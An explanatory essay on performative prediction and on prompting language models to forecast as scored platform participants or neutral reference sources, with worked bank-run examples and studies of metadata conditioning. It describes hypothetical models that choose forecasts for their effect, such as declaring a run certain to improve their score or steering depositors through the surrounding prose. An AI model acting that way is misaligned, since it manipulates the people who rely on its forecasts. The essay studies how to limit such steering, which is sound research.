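# Asking language models to forecast as scored sources, and whether this limits steering

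## What is steering by forecast, and what does the proposal ask of the model?

Steering by forecast means choosing a forecast, or the words around it, for its effect on events or readers rather than for its accuracy. It is possible wherever the people who read a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose a newspaper asks a large language model how likely a bank is to suffer a run this month, and prints the answer. If the number is high, more depositors who read it will withdraw their money, making a run more likely, while if it is low, most will leave their money where it is. A model with any preference about how things turn out, even a preference for being right, could therefore choose its number accordingly.

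One possible remedy is for the user to prompt the model to write the forecast as an entry on a forecasting platform, as the work of a forecaster with a good record, or as a passage in a neutral reference work, instead of asking the question directly. Whether this would make the model less likely to push depositors one way or the other depends on what counts as pushing. The bank example helps clarify this because a forecast there can be accurate even if the model was steering, or wrong even if it wasn't.

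People have growing reason to ask models for forecasts and to act on the answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because it extrapolates from predictions that superforecasters made in 2024, but it would still be reasonable for a depositor to listen to a model's forecast.

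### Predictive models and scored forecasts

The proposal treats a language model as a predictive model, one that has learned to predict text. Conditioning means giving such a model some text or a label and letting it predict what would go with it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares this to looking at the world through a camera. The model infers what sort of world would have produced the text so far, then predicts what the camera would show next. Source conditioning is the special case in which the text identifies where a document comes from or who wrote it.

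The camera comparison also shows that a user can condition the model only on observations, never directly on facts. The user can easily show the model a page that looks like a careful forecaster's entry, but that doesn't mean a careful forecaster wrote it, and the model may infer a different source.

A forecasting platform is a website where people put probabilities on future events and later find out how well they did. Much of the work goes into resolution, the official settlement of a question. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, one such platform, advise question writers to provide a fallback in case a data source stops publishing, avoid questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, and leave the final decision to the platform. In its tournaments, Metaculus posts a leaderboard once a question has resolved and divides the prize money by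 performance at the end. Such a platform is a scored source, and so is an individual forecaster whose predictions someone records, checks against outcomes and scores.

The simplest score in common use is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported benchmark scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in its sample. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which gives minus infinity to a forecaster who assigned 0% to what then happened, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

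Both scores are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what he or she really believes. With the Brier score it is easy to see why. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and a little algebra turns this into

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The left term measures how far the stated number p is from the belief q, and it is zero when the two are equal. The right term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. The forecaster can't change the right term because it doesn't contain p, so the forecaster scores best by stating q.

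That argument covers only one forecaster's own score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how it can fail where a platform ranks people against each other. A forecaster can open puppet accounts and fill them with bad predictions to look better by comparison. The bank example has a different problem. The argument assumes that the forecast doesn't affect q, but the newspaper's forecast does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and most later work on scoring has kept it.

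### When the forecast moves the event

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the term to the "performative utterance" in the philosophy of language, an utterance that performs an act, such as making a promise. In one of the survey's examples, a family learns that a model predicts children's success at school partly from the number of books in the house, so the family buys books. A performative prediction can bring about what it predicts or prevent it. Boeken and colleagues give an example of prevention, in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads policy makers to impose social distancing, and infections then do not rise.

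To reason about such cases one needs a response function, f(p): the probability of the event after publication of the forecast p. A forecast is a fixed point if it is accurate after publication, so that f(p) = p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run, and give the depositors this response:

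f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The curve is invented, and nobody has fitted it to real depositors. It is useful because it has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where one of the brackets is zero and so the correction is zero. Everywhere else, the printed number differs from the real chance. For example, if the newspaper prints 30%, the correction is 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054, and the chance of a run is 24.6%.

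The expected Brier score follows from the formula above, with f(p) in place of q.

| Forecast in the newspaper | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all perfectly accurate, but 60% scores far worse than the other two because it leaves the bank's outcome nearly as uncertain as a coin toss. The 10% and 90% forecasts score the same, although the difference between them matters to depositors.

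Of all the possible forecasts from 0 to 1, the one with the best expected score is inaccurate. If the newspaper says a run is certain, the run becomes about 95% likely and the expected score is about 0.054. The argument for honesty no longer holds because the unpredictability term is now f(p)(1 − f(p)), which the forecaster can change through its choice of forecast. By saying 100% instead of 90%, the forecaster loses about 0.003 through inaccuracy but gains about 0.039 because the event has become easier to predict. The net gain of 0.036 on this one question is larger than the average gap of 0.020 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

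The forecaster would still overstate the danger, at the depositors' expense, under the logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. Nobody would announce 100% under the logarithmic score, because that report would carry a 5% chance of a score of minus infinity. But the best report is then about 97%, which makes the run about 94% likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the bank is a typical case. The score-maximising report is the forecast with the best expected score, counting the forecast's own effect on the outcome. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true belief gets the best expected score. They prove that for every such rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has only that fixed point but gives a different report a better expected score. The function can even be one where any change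 in the forecast produces a smaller change in the event's probability. They also show that if a response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, then with probability one, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both score-maximising and a fixed point.

A short calculation shows why for the Brier score. At a fixed point the inaccuracy term is at its minimum of zero, so a small change in p hardly affects it. The unpredictability term changes at the rate f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. This rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the fixed point is 50%. Otherwise the forecaster can improve its expected score by moving the forecast slightly in one direction. At the bank's 90% fixed point the slope is 0.64 and the rate is −0.51, so raising the forecast by one percentage point improves the expected score by about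 0.005.

We can't safely assume that rewarding accuracy will make a forecaster honest once people read its forecasts, though none of this shows that any language model maximises such a score.

### Influence, honesty and steering

A forecast can change an event without the forecaster steering it. Suppose a model studies the bank's accounts and arrives at 30% without any regard to readers, and the chance of a run drops to 24.6% once the forecast is published. The forecast had an effect, but the effect played no part in the choice of the number. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, notes that if every forecast open to an expert would shift the probability, then strictly speaking the expert has no choice but to manipulate the world. A definition of steering that included every such forecast would not help much in deciding which prompts to use.

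Now take a model that does allow for its readers. It calculates what would happen if the newspaper printed 30%, and gets 24.6%. It repeats the calculation with 24.6% and gets 19.5%. Continuing this way leads to 10%, where the printed number and the real chance agree, so 10% is an honest forecast that allows for its own effect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition in its design for a safe forecasting system. A number is fit for release if the system would still predict it given that it has been released. The paper draws what seems the right line between a system that honestly predicts consequences, including those of its own answers, and one that makes predictions in order to bring consequences about.

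Honesty of this kind does not always determine which forecast to give. If the same procedure had started from 65% instead of 30%, it would have climbed to 90%, and that forecast would have been just as true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concludes that even a purely predictive AI may in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to issue. There may also be no honest forecast. Boeken and colleagues construct a simple version of the Covid-19 case in which any forecast above 50% triggers measures that prevent the outbreak and any lower forecast lets it happen, so no forecast can be right.

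A model steers when it chooses a forecast because of the effect that forecast will have. It might give 100% because that makes the event easy to predict, 90% because something in its training has left it with a bias toward dramatic outcomes, or 10% because that makes the bank more likely to survive. Many readers will object to counting the last case as a fault, since if 10% and 90% would both be accurate and 90% would ruin several thousand people, the model ought to choose 10%.

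This view has some merit. Oesterheld and colleagues say people might want a very capable forecaster to choose good fixed points over bad ones, or might instead want one that doesn't consider its influence at all. Rubi and Johannes reply in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on AI systems that only answer questions, that a model needs a correct idea of which outcome is better for humanity in order to select it. This brings back the problem that made people want a mere predictor. The reply may sound pedantic in the case of the bank, but less so if the question is who will win an election. Either way, the benevolent 10% is still steering in the sense used here, because the model chose that forecast for its effect.

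The number alone may not show why the model chose it. A model could forecast 10% after patient iteration or because it wished to save the bank, and the two forecasts would be equally accurate and have the same expected score. To tell them apart, one has to look at how the model's answers change when the stakes or the readership change.

Language models rarely answer with only a number. The newspaper might print the 10% under an account of two banks that failed last year, or next to a reminder that the state insures small deposits. Both passages could be true, but they would affect a nervous depositor differently. The response function therefore depends on the whole text, while the Brier score covers only the probability, so a model could keep an excellent score while steering entirely through the surrounding prose.

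### Blindness to consequences

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle, meaning a system that only answers questions, consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its own prediction when choosing it, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. Consequence-blindness would rule out steering, because the model treats the rest of the world as fixed and so has only one valid prediction. A consequence-aware model that maximises its score can choose among several self-fulfilling predictions. In their example, a forecast of 80% would make itself true and so would a forecast of 30%. The score-maximiser picks 80% because it makes the outcome more predictable (its expected Brier score is 0.16, against 0.21, and lower is better). For a model that reports its estimates truthfully, truthful reporting alone doesn't determine which forecast to give, so it needs another way to break the tie.

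Blindness can make a forecast less accurate. In the bank example, a blind model that arrives at 30% is off by 5.4 percentage points as soon as the newspaper appears. The error is far larger in the Covid-19 example, where the model predicts an outbreak, the authorities act, and the outbreak does not come. Few people would blame the model for that, but sometimes it cannot satisfy both a user who wants the number to be right after publication and a user who wants a number chosen without regard to its effects.

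Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness a somewhat nebulous concept, because a prediction can affect its own chances of coming true in many ways. The people who asked for it may react to it. Other AI systems may anticipate it and adjust their own predictions. It may also change which questions people ask next, and so how difficult later forecasts are. A model could ignore one of these effects while still taking another into account.

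Consequence-blindness is sufficient to exclude steering, at least if it covers every route by which a forecast could affect the outcome, but it may not be necessary. The system that Bengio and colleagues describe is supposed to predict the effects of its forecasts without favouring any outcome. The iteration from 30% to 10% similarly uses knowledge of the depositors but is not designed to make them act in any particular way. Whether ordinary training produces either kind of model is a separate question, since historical data contain few cases in which the model's own forecast had any effect.

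### The proposal

Under the proposal, the user changes what the model has to predict without changing the model itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggested a similar approach, in which models are trained on text labelled with its date and web address so that a user could later ask for an article from a reliable source. They wanted the model's best attempt at a real document instead of a piece of fiction. The proposal goes further by using this technique to limit steering, and it does so in three forms.

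One form of the prompt imitates an entry on a forecasting platform. It gives the question about the bank, the resolution criteria and the closing date, and stops where a participant's probability would appear. The hope is that participants mostly try to match the outcome, because their scores depend on it, and that a model predicting their text will produce probabilities chosen for the same purpose.

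Another form of the prompt describes the forecast's author, for example as someone who has answered several hundred resolved questions and ranks near the top of the table. The hope is that a long, good record is hard to acquire without following the evidence, so this description will lead the model to forecast as a careful person would, rather than as a partisan or an alarmist.

In the remaining form, the model is not scored and instead writes as a neutral reference source, such as an encyclopedia or a statistical office. These publishers tend to avoid exhortation and colourful detail, so the hope is that the model's wording will put less pressure on readers, a kind of steering that scores do not measure.

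In each case the user asks the model to predict what a certain kind of author would write, and relies on that author's restraint. We can't tell from the prompt alone how a label changes the model's text, or whether a tendency to steer that training has left in the model could survive the change of author. But the bank example already rules out judging the result by the model's average Brier score on questions like this, where the public reads the forecast before the event. If a platform-style prompt improved that score, the model might have become better at estimating what depositors will do, but it might equally have moved its forecast from 90% to 100%.

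## How does naming a source change what a language model writes?

A language model learns from text by a great many authors, and a short question could have come from several of them. "Will the bank suffer a run this month?" might open a newspaper column, a worried post on a message board or a question page on a forecasting platform, and the model has to continue the text without knowing which. For a good predictor, the probability of any continuation is a weighted average over the possible sources:

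P(text | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(text | s, prompt).

P(s | prompt) is the weight the model gives source s, given everything in the prompt, and P(text | s, prompt) is the chance that this source would continue the prompt with this text. Naming a source changes the weights but not what the model has learned about each source.

As an invented example, suppose that a model given only the bare question writes as a columnist 60% of the time, as an anonymous commenter 30% of the time and as a forecaster with a scored record 10% of the time. On average, the columnist puts the chance of a run at 40%, the commenter at 60% and the forecaster at 10%, so the model's answers average 43%. The user then lays the question out as a platform entry. Suppose this layout is 50 times as likely to come from the forecaster as from either of the others. By Bayes' rule, the shares become about 10%, 5% and 85%,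 and the average answer falls to about 16%. The columnist would still say 40%, but the model now writes as the columnist less often. About one answer in seven still comes from the columnist or the commenter.

The weights on the possible sources also change as the model writes, because each sentence becomes part of the text it continues. If a platform-style answer begins with a line about queues outside the branches, the columnist becomes more likely again, and the rest of the answer may read like the columnist's work. A user could avoid this by asking for the probability before any prose, but the model then couldn't reason in writing first.

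The formula describes an ideal predictor. A trained network need not contain a list of sources, but there is some evidence that networks represent something similar. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to identify which of 13 Guardian writers had written an article. The classifiers used a language model's internal activations after it had processed at most 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of the article. Those using activations from the later layers identified the author of every test article correctly.

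Reweighting sources can't make up for a lack of training data from one of them. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained models on news from three continents and tested them on news from the fourth. They predicted this text worse than models trained on all four, and labels giving its origin didn't close the gap. Forecasters may present a similar problem. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used a web corpus in which no forecasting platform was among the 50 most common sites. English Wikipedia, the most common, supplied about 0.26% of the documents, and a fan-fiction archive supplied about 0.15%. Reweighting sources also can't remove a bias that runs through the model's writing for every source.

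### Three sample prompts

For the bank in the newspaper, here called Northgate, a prompt in the style of a forecasting platform might read:

> Will Northgate Bank limit or suspend withdrawals before 1 January 2027?
> Resolves Yes if the bank or its regulator announces a limit or suspension by 31 December 2026. Otherwise resolves No.
> Opened 5 December 2026. Closes 30 December 2026.
> Participant's probability of Yes:

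A prompt that describes a forecaster with a good record might read:

> The forecaster below has answered 412 questions that have since resolved. She ranks 9th of 3,100 participants by Brier score.
> Question: Will Northgate Bank limit or suspend withdrawals before 1 January 2027?
> Her probability, followed by her reasons:

And one in the style of a neutral reference work:

> Northgate Bank
> Encyclopedia entry, last revised 5 December 2026
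> Section: Deposits and liquidity
> The likelihood that the bank would limit withdrawals before the end of 2026

The encyclopedia prompt is awkward because encyclopedias report other people's forecasts and rarely make their own. The model will most likely write either a sentence without a number or a number credited to an analyst it may have invented. It would probably be better to get the number from one of the other prompts, then ask for encyclopedic prose around it.

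### A page that looks like a forecast

The invented numbers were based on the assumption that a platform layout is strong evidence of a forecaster, but how strong it is depends on the probability the model gives to other sources. The prompt is only evidence of where the page came from, and the same page could be a blogger's copy, an invented example in a forecasting course or a scene in a thriller. It could also be a prompt that somebody wrote to get a forecast from a language model, in which case the author to imitate is an AI.

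Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading of a paper that promised a full solution to the AI alignment problem, and the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report" to the heading, it produced text announcing a full solution and beginning to outline it. They point out that nobody can tell from the text whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or just a prediction of an article that claims to have one. The forecaster prompt, which describes its author as ranked 9th of 3,100, has the same problem. It might lead the model to reason more carefully, or only to adopt a highly ranked forecaster's confident tone.

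Dates also cause trouble, because a useful forecast must be dated later than most or all of the model's training text. Hubinger and colleagues asked an older model, text-davinci-002, to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but not consistently. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. They tentatively concluded that such models treated text from the future as fiction. Newer models may not, but if one does, its forecast could suffer badly, because banks in fiction tend to fail when their solvency is in question.

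The user can add evidence that the page is real. For their own example, Hubinger and colleagues suggest reports of the document on several days, technical commentary from other sources and signed testimonials. A platform page could similarly include earlier resolved questions and a comment thread. But by Bayes' rule, a detail makes it more probable that the page is real only if the detail is more likely on a real page than on an imitation. A comment thread helps to rule out a careless parody, but not an imitation by a careful prompt writer, who would have added one too.

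Hubinger and colleagues also propose a stronger remedy, which is to train the model on text labelled with its genuine date and web address. The developer who assembles the training data attaches these labels, whereas anyone can type a platform's name at the top of a page. The researchers want developers to commit to keeping the labels genuine in training and to make this obvious to the model, so that it has little reason to treat a label as forged. Users could then attach a platform's address to a forecast that nobody has made. Hubinger and colleagues think this false label should still work as long as false labels never appear in training, because the model should have learned only how its developers collected the training data.

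The label is still only evidence of the source, and a model trained on some mislabelled documents will assign some probability to the label being wrong. Even an accurate web address only establishes where a text appeared. A platform's address covers posts by its best and worst participants, including jokes and arguments, so the user may need to describe the author too.

Developers could also train the model to predict labels, which would let a user check the weights instead of guessing them. Hubinger and colleagues propose inserting the address and date at random points in a document, so that a user can get the model's prediction of the text's source at any point. Fan and colleagues did something similar in *Beyond URLs*, where they put the address after the document and trained the model to predict it. The model averaged 46.8 on nine standard tests, against 46.7 with ordinary training, so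 the extra task did no visible harm. If such a model were given the Northgate page, the probability it assigned to a forecasting platform's address would be an estimate of the weight that matters.

### What labels do in practice

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of genuine labels. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the domain name of each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the text, and trained the model to predict only the text, not the label. For the last 10%, they left the labels out so that the model would also work without them. This step was needed because a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests without labels, compared with 55.7 for a standard model.

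Gao and colleagues then put an address in front of the test questions, choosing one to suit each test. The standard model's average rose from 55.7 to 55.8, and the average of the model trained with labels rose from 56.7 to 57.2. They trained each model only once, but when they repeated the last tenth of the standard model's training on different data, the average varied by about 0.1. So the gain of 0.5 is probably real, and the gain of 0.1 could easily be noise. But on the easier of two science tests, both models did worse with a label than without one.

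In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) could not reproduce the training benefit with Gao and colleagues' schedule, perhaps because they used different data and a different test suite. They did find a benefit when they mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training. Giving the model a suitable web address at inference then raised its average on nine tests, again by half a point, from 47.8 to 48.3.

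Labels can have larger effects when the prompt contains little else. Gao and colleagues gave their model questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, without any worked examples. It answered 54.7% correctly with no label, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The 4chan label lowered the score by only 1.1 points, so most of the gap between the two labels came from the gain with factmonster.com. Part of that gain may have come from the label marking the text as a quiz, because a trivia site's pages look a lot like the test.

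The closest evidence for the reference-work prompt is about toxicity. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 short texts from each model and scored them with an automatic classifier for toxic comments. Putting en.wikipedia.org in front lowered the average toxicity of both models, more so in the one trained with labels. So a label can change the manner of a text as well as its accuracy, to some extent even in a model that never saw labels in training. Toxicity is a crude measure for our purposes, because a calm paragraph about two banks that failed last year could frighten depositors without containing any toxic words.

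A label may also bring false claims with it. Fan and colleagues asked their model to continue "Paris is known for" under different web addresses. Under reddit.com, it wrote chattily about food, fashion and nightlife. Under nytimes.com, it produced a tidy numbered list that included the false claim that Paris is the largest city in Europe. Under a medical news site, it credited Paris with the discovery of insulin, which happened in Toronto. The model was small and made mistakes under every label, but the nytimes.com list shows that a model can copy a newspaper's style without the fact-checking behind it.

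Fan and colleagues got these continuations by exaggerating the label's influence. For each possible next token, they took the model's score without the label and added γ times the difference that the label made:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and higher values exaggerate the label's effect. Given a label for a personal blog about fashion, the model wrote that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him because of his taste in makeup when γ was 2, and because of too much jewelry when γ was 4. A user might want to exaggerate a forecaster's caution in the same way, but Fan and colleagues warn that the adjusted scores no longer faithfully represent the model's uncertainty. A probability of a bank run calculated from those scores would therefore mean very little.

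### Does the model need to see labels in training?

A standard model hardly responded to quiz-site addresses, which suggests that labels have to appear in training to work. Mukherjee and colleagues compared labels in training with labels in the prompt more directly. They asked questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and counted how often changing only the location in the prompt moved a model's preference toward the right answer for both locations.

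| Model size | Labels only in the prompt | Labels in training and in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Most of the effect therefore needed no labelled training, at least when the label contained a country's name, which appears often in any model's training data. The larger model also made far better use of labels it had never trained on. Today's leading models are much larger, so plain words may be enough to tell them which source the user means. But labelled training also helped the larger model more, by 2.77 percentage points compared with 1.74 for the smaller one, and Mukherjee and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters.

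Training with labels can also make a model worse at working without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, a 2025 study with artificial languages, found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden source of a short prompt. With longer prompts they caught up, and then did better on downstream tasks. A model that is usually given the source has less practice in inferring it from the text, which is the P(s | prompt) term in the mixture. When asking such a model a one-line question, it therefore helps to include the label or write a longer prompt.

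At least one developer has trained a released model on labeled text. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, each training text came with a readable line giving its content type, language, domain and source. The labels were meant to make training more efficient, and the report provides no evidence that they restrain the model.

### Association and verified provenance

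Many of the web addresses in these experiments were made up. Gao and colleagues invented factquizmaster.com for one test and socialskillsassessment.com for another, and the half-point gain in their average comes from a set of such names. The model can't have learned that factquizmaster.com is reliable if the site never existed. Presumably the words "fact" and "quiz" led it to draw on what it had learned from pages with similar names.

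Honest users can describe a forecaster that never existed and still get some of the benefit, so the benefit is not evidence of a link to any real record of accuracy. A name like superforecastdaily.com might work as well as the address of a platform that has scored its participants for ten years. If the model associates such names with bold predictions, it will write bold predictions.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each address in training with a random string of characters, so that documents from the same site shared a meaningless label. The model averaged 56.7 on the ten tests, the same as with readable addresses. A user couldn't invent a plausible random string, because it would resemble nothing in training. Any effect such a label had on a forecast would therefore have to come from the documents that carried it. Developers who wanted labels to stand strictly for provenance could use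 strings like these and publish a list of which site each one represents. They would lose the flexibility of invented names, and each label would still cover the bad forecasters on its site.

A label that only asserts quality seems to have little effect. Fan and colleagues trained a model with a score for each document's educational value, then put the top score in front of the test questions. Its average test score rose from 46.6 to 47.0, barely above the 46.7 of a model trained without labels. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that quality scores sped up training only when they were fine-grained, and that a three-level scale made no noticeable difference. These results are a reason to doubt that calling someone "an excellent forecaster" will have much effect by itself. Details about the platform, the number of questions and the kind of forecast give the model more information.

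### Can a model learn which sources to believe?

So far the label has only selected whose text the model imitates. It could have a deeper effect if the model learned during training to rely more on some sources than others, and used what those sources said in everything it writes. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this.

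Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases (for example, that a certain alias meant Cleopatra) and on questions and answers about the people behind them. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model further on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned which one was reliable from the earlier training.

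The effect, measured only on artificial data, was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It was stronger in larger models, and it grew as the tag became a better guide to whether a definition was right. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

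If something similar happens in ordinary training, a model might come to treat a forecasting platform as reliable because later news tends to agree with the platform's forecasts. But the model in this experiment learned only which tag agreed with the rest of its data, without any access to the truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could come to treat widespread conspiracy theories as reliable in the same way. A platform whose forecasts bring about the events they predict would also look reliable.

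Later work gives less reason to expect models to discount unreliable text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that asserted false facts, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. Classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations then labeled most of the false facts as true, except the most egregious. The models seldom rejected the false facts even when the researchers gave them more time to reason and told them to consider how reliable their knowledge was. *The SMeL Test* (2025) put synthetic documents from more and less trustworthy sources into the prompt. Models had difficulty discarding the untrustworthy documents, even with at most two relevant sources to compare.

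Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how strongly a named source moves an answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to three small reasoning models and added a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or the same with a friend or a dog in place of the professor. The hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer, log(p/(1 − p)), by an amount that on average hardly depended on how likely the model had thought that answer before. The increase was roughly

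Δ = α + η,

where α depends on the source and η on the question and the suggested answer. If Δ were 1, for example, an answer at 10% would rise to 23% and one at 50% would rise to 73%. The professor had more influence than the others, but the friend and the dog had almost the same.

The models also failed to adjust for a source's stated track record. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its opinion should change nothing, and a source that is always wrong should make its suggested answer less likely. Two of the models moved toward the suggested answer in both cases. They moved away from it when told "the answer is not (X)", so they could understand a denial. These models have only two or three billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model adjusts how much it trusts a source based on a record such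 as "9th of 3,100 participants".

The professor in this experiment offers an opinion, whereas the source in the Northgate prompts is the author the model imitates. A real platform page often contains both, since it asks for a participant's forecast and may display other participants' forecasts next to the question. If the page shows a crowd forecast of 40%, the model's answer will probably move toward 40%, whether or not the crowd is reliable.

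### Four ways to apply the condition

There are four practical ways to make a model write as a scored or neutral source, and they differ in who can use them.

| Method | What it involves | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instruction | Asking in plain words for an answer in the role of a forecaster or reference work | Any user |
| Copied page format | Laying out the prompt as a real page, with several finished entries before the open one | Any user, most naturally with a model that has had no chat training |
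| Trained source label | Putting a platform's address where the training documents had theirs | Users of a model trained with labels |
| Fine-tuning on platform data | Continuing the model's training on entries from the platform | Developers, and users who can fine-tune the model |

A persona instruction, which tells the model to act as a forecaster, is the easiest way to name a source and probably the weakest. Companies train chat models to answer as an assistant, so the most likely author of the reply is an assistant playing a forecaster, with the assistant's usual habits. The instruction is also weak evidence that a forecaster wrote what follows, because it fits many situations and most of them don't involve one. Researchers have tested whether such instructions improve accuracy, which is a separate question.

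A copied page gives the model much more information. Ten finished entries in a platform's format very likely come from the platform or a good imitation of it, and they let the model infer details of the source that the user never thought to describe. However, the probabilities in the entries also affect the model's forecast. If all ten concern sound banks and give probabilities below 5%, the model will probably give Northgate a low probability as well. The user should pick entries on varied subjects, with both high and low forecasts, without looking at which ones turned out right.

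A trained label is short and adds no example numbers to the prompt. The evidence for trained labels comes from small models that had completed only their first round of training. Gao and colleagues say they did not study how labels interact with the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. That training might teach the model to ignore an address at the top of the page, or to comment on it.

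Hubinger and colleagues treat fine-tuning as another form of conditioning, and a small amount may only shift the mixture weights toward participants whose writing the model has already learned. With enough data, fine-tuning also changes P(text | s, prompt), because the model learns new things about how participants write. It is therefore the only one of the four methods that can help when forecasters were rare in the original training data, though the model would also learn their bad habits.

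Developers would also have to decide whether to train the model to imitate participants' entries or to reward it for its score. If its published forecasts can affect the outcome, rewarding its score gives it an incentive to tell depositors that a bank run is certain, because that forecast can help cause the run.

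## Why might scored sources steer less than other authors?

Changing the author that a model imitates only helps if the new author steers less. In the Northgate example, a platform layout shifts most of the weight from a columnist and an anonymous commenter to a forecaster with a scored record. She has less reason than they do to pressure depositors, because of how she earns her rewards, how little her entry matters, who settles the question and how little she usually writes. Each of these reasons rests on an assumption that doesn't hold for every forecasting platform.

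### Accuracy and attention

A columnist's income depends on readers. A column that describes anxious customers and puts the chance of a bank run at 40% will probably attract more readers than one that puts it at 10%, and few people will go back and check the forecast if the bank survives. A participant on a forecasting platform gains nothing from a dramatic number unless it turns out to be right.

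Exaggeration also loses forecasters points. The Baseline score at Metaculus gives 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. Under this rule, someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect to gain 28 points by forecasting 80% but to lose 34 by forecasting 99%. A model that imitates such people can copy their restraint without having the goal of earning points.

This assumes that the platform's scores reward accuracy. In 2021, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* showed that the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, another large platform, was not proper. Early forecasts counted for the whole score if a question resolved early, but for only a small part if it ran to its planned end. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. A forecaster who knew this would get the best expected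 score by forecasting 74% for the first two weeks.

Questions about bank runs have this structure, because they can resolve Yes on any day but can't resolve No until the end. A model that had learned from such entries might overstate the danger to Northgate, although none of the forecasters was trying to influence depositors. Metaculus avoids the problem by averaging scores over every day up to the planned closing date, and it scores the days after an early resolution as zero.

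Prizes can also distort forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* simulated a perfect forecaster in a tournament with 30 other players and only five questions. Honest forecasts put her in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting her answers to two questions raised this to 17.3%. The incentive to distort any one answer became much weaker after about ten questions.

Metaculus now pays each participant in proportion to the square of their total score, and calls this "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. Independence matters because correlated questions can reward gambling on a single outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who guesses the winner of an election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. If the election is a coin toss, this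 forecaster has an even chance of an excellent result, and a much better chance of coming first than someone who reports their uncertainty honestly.

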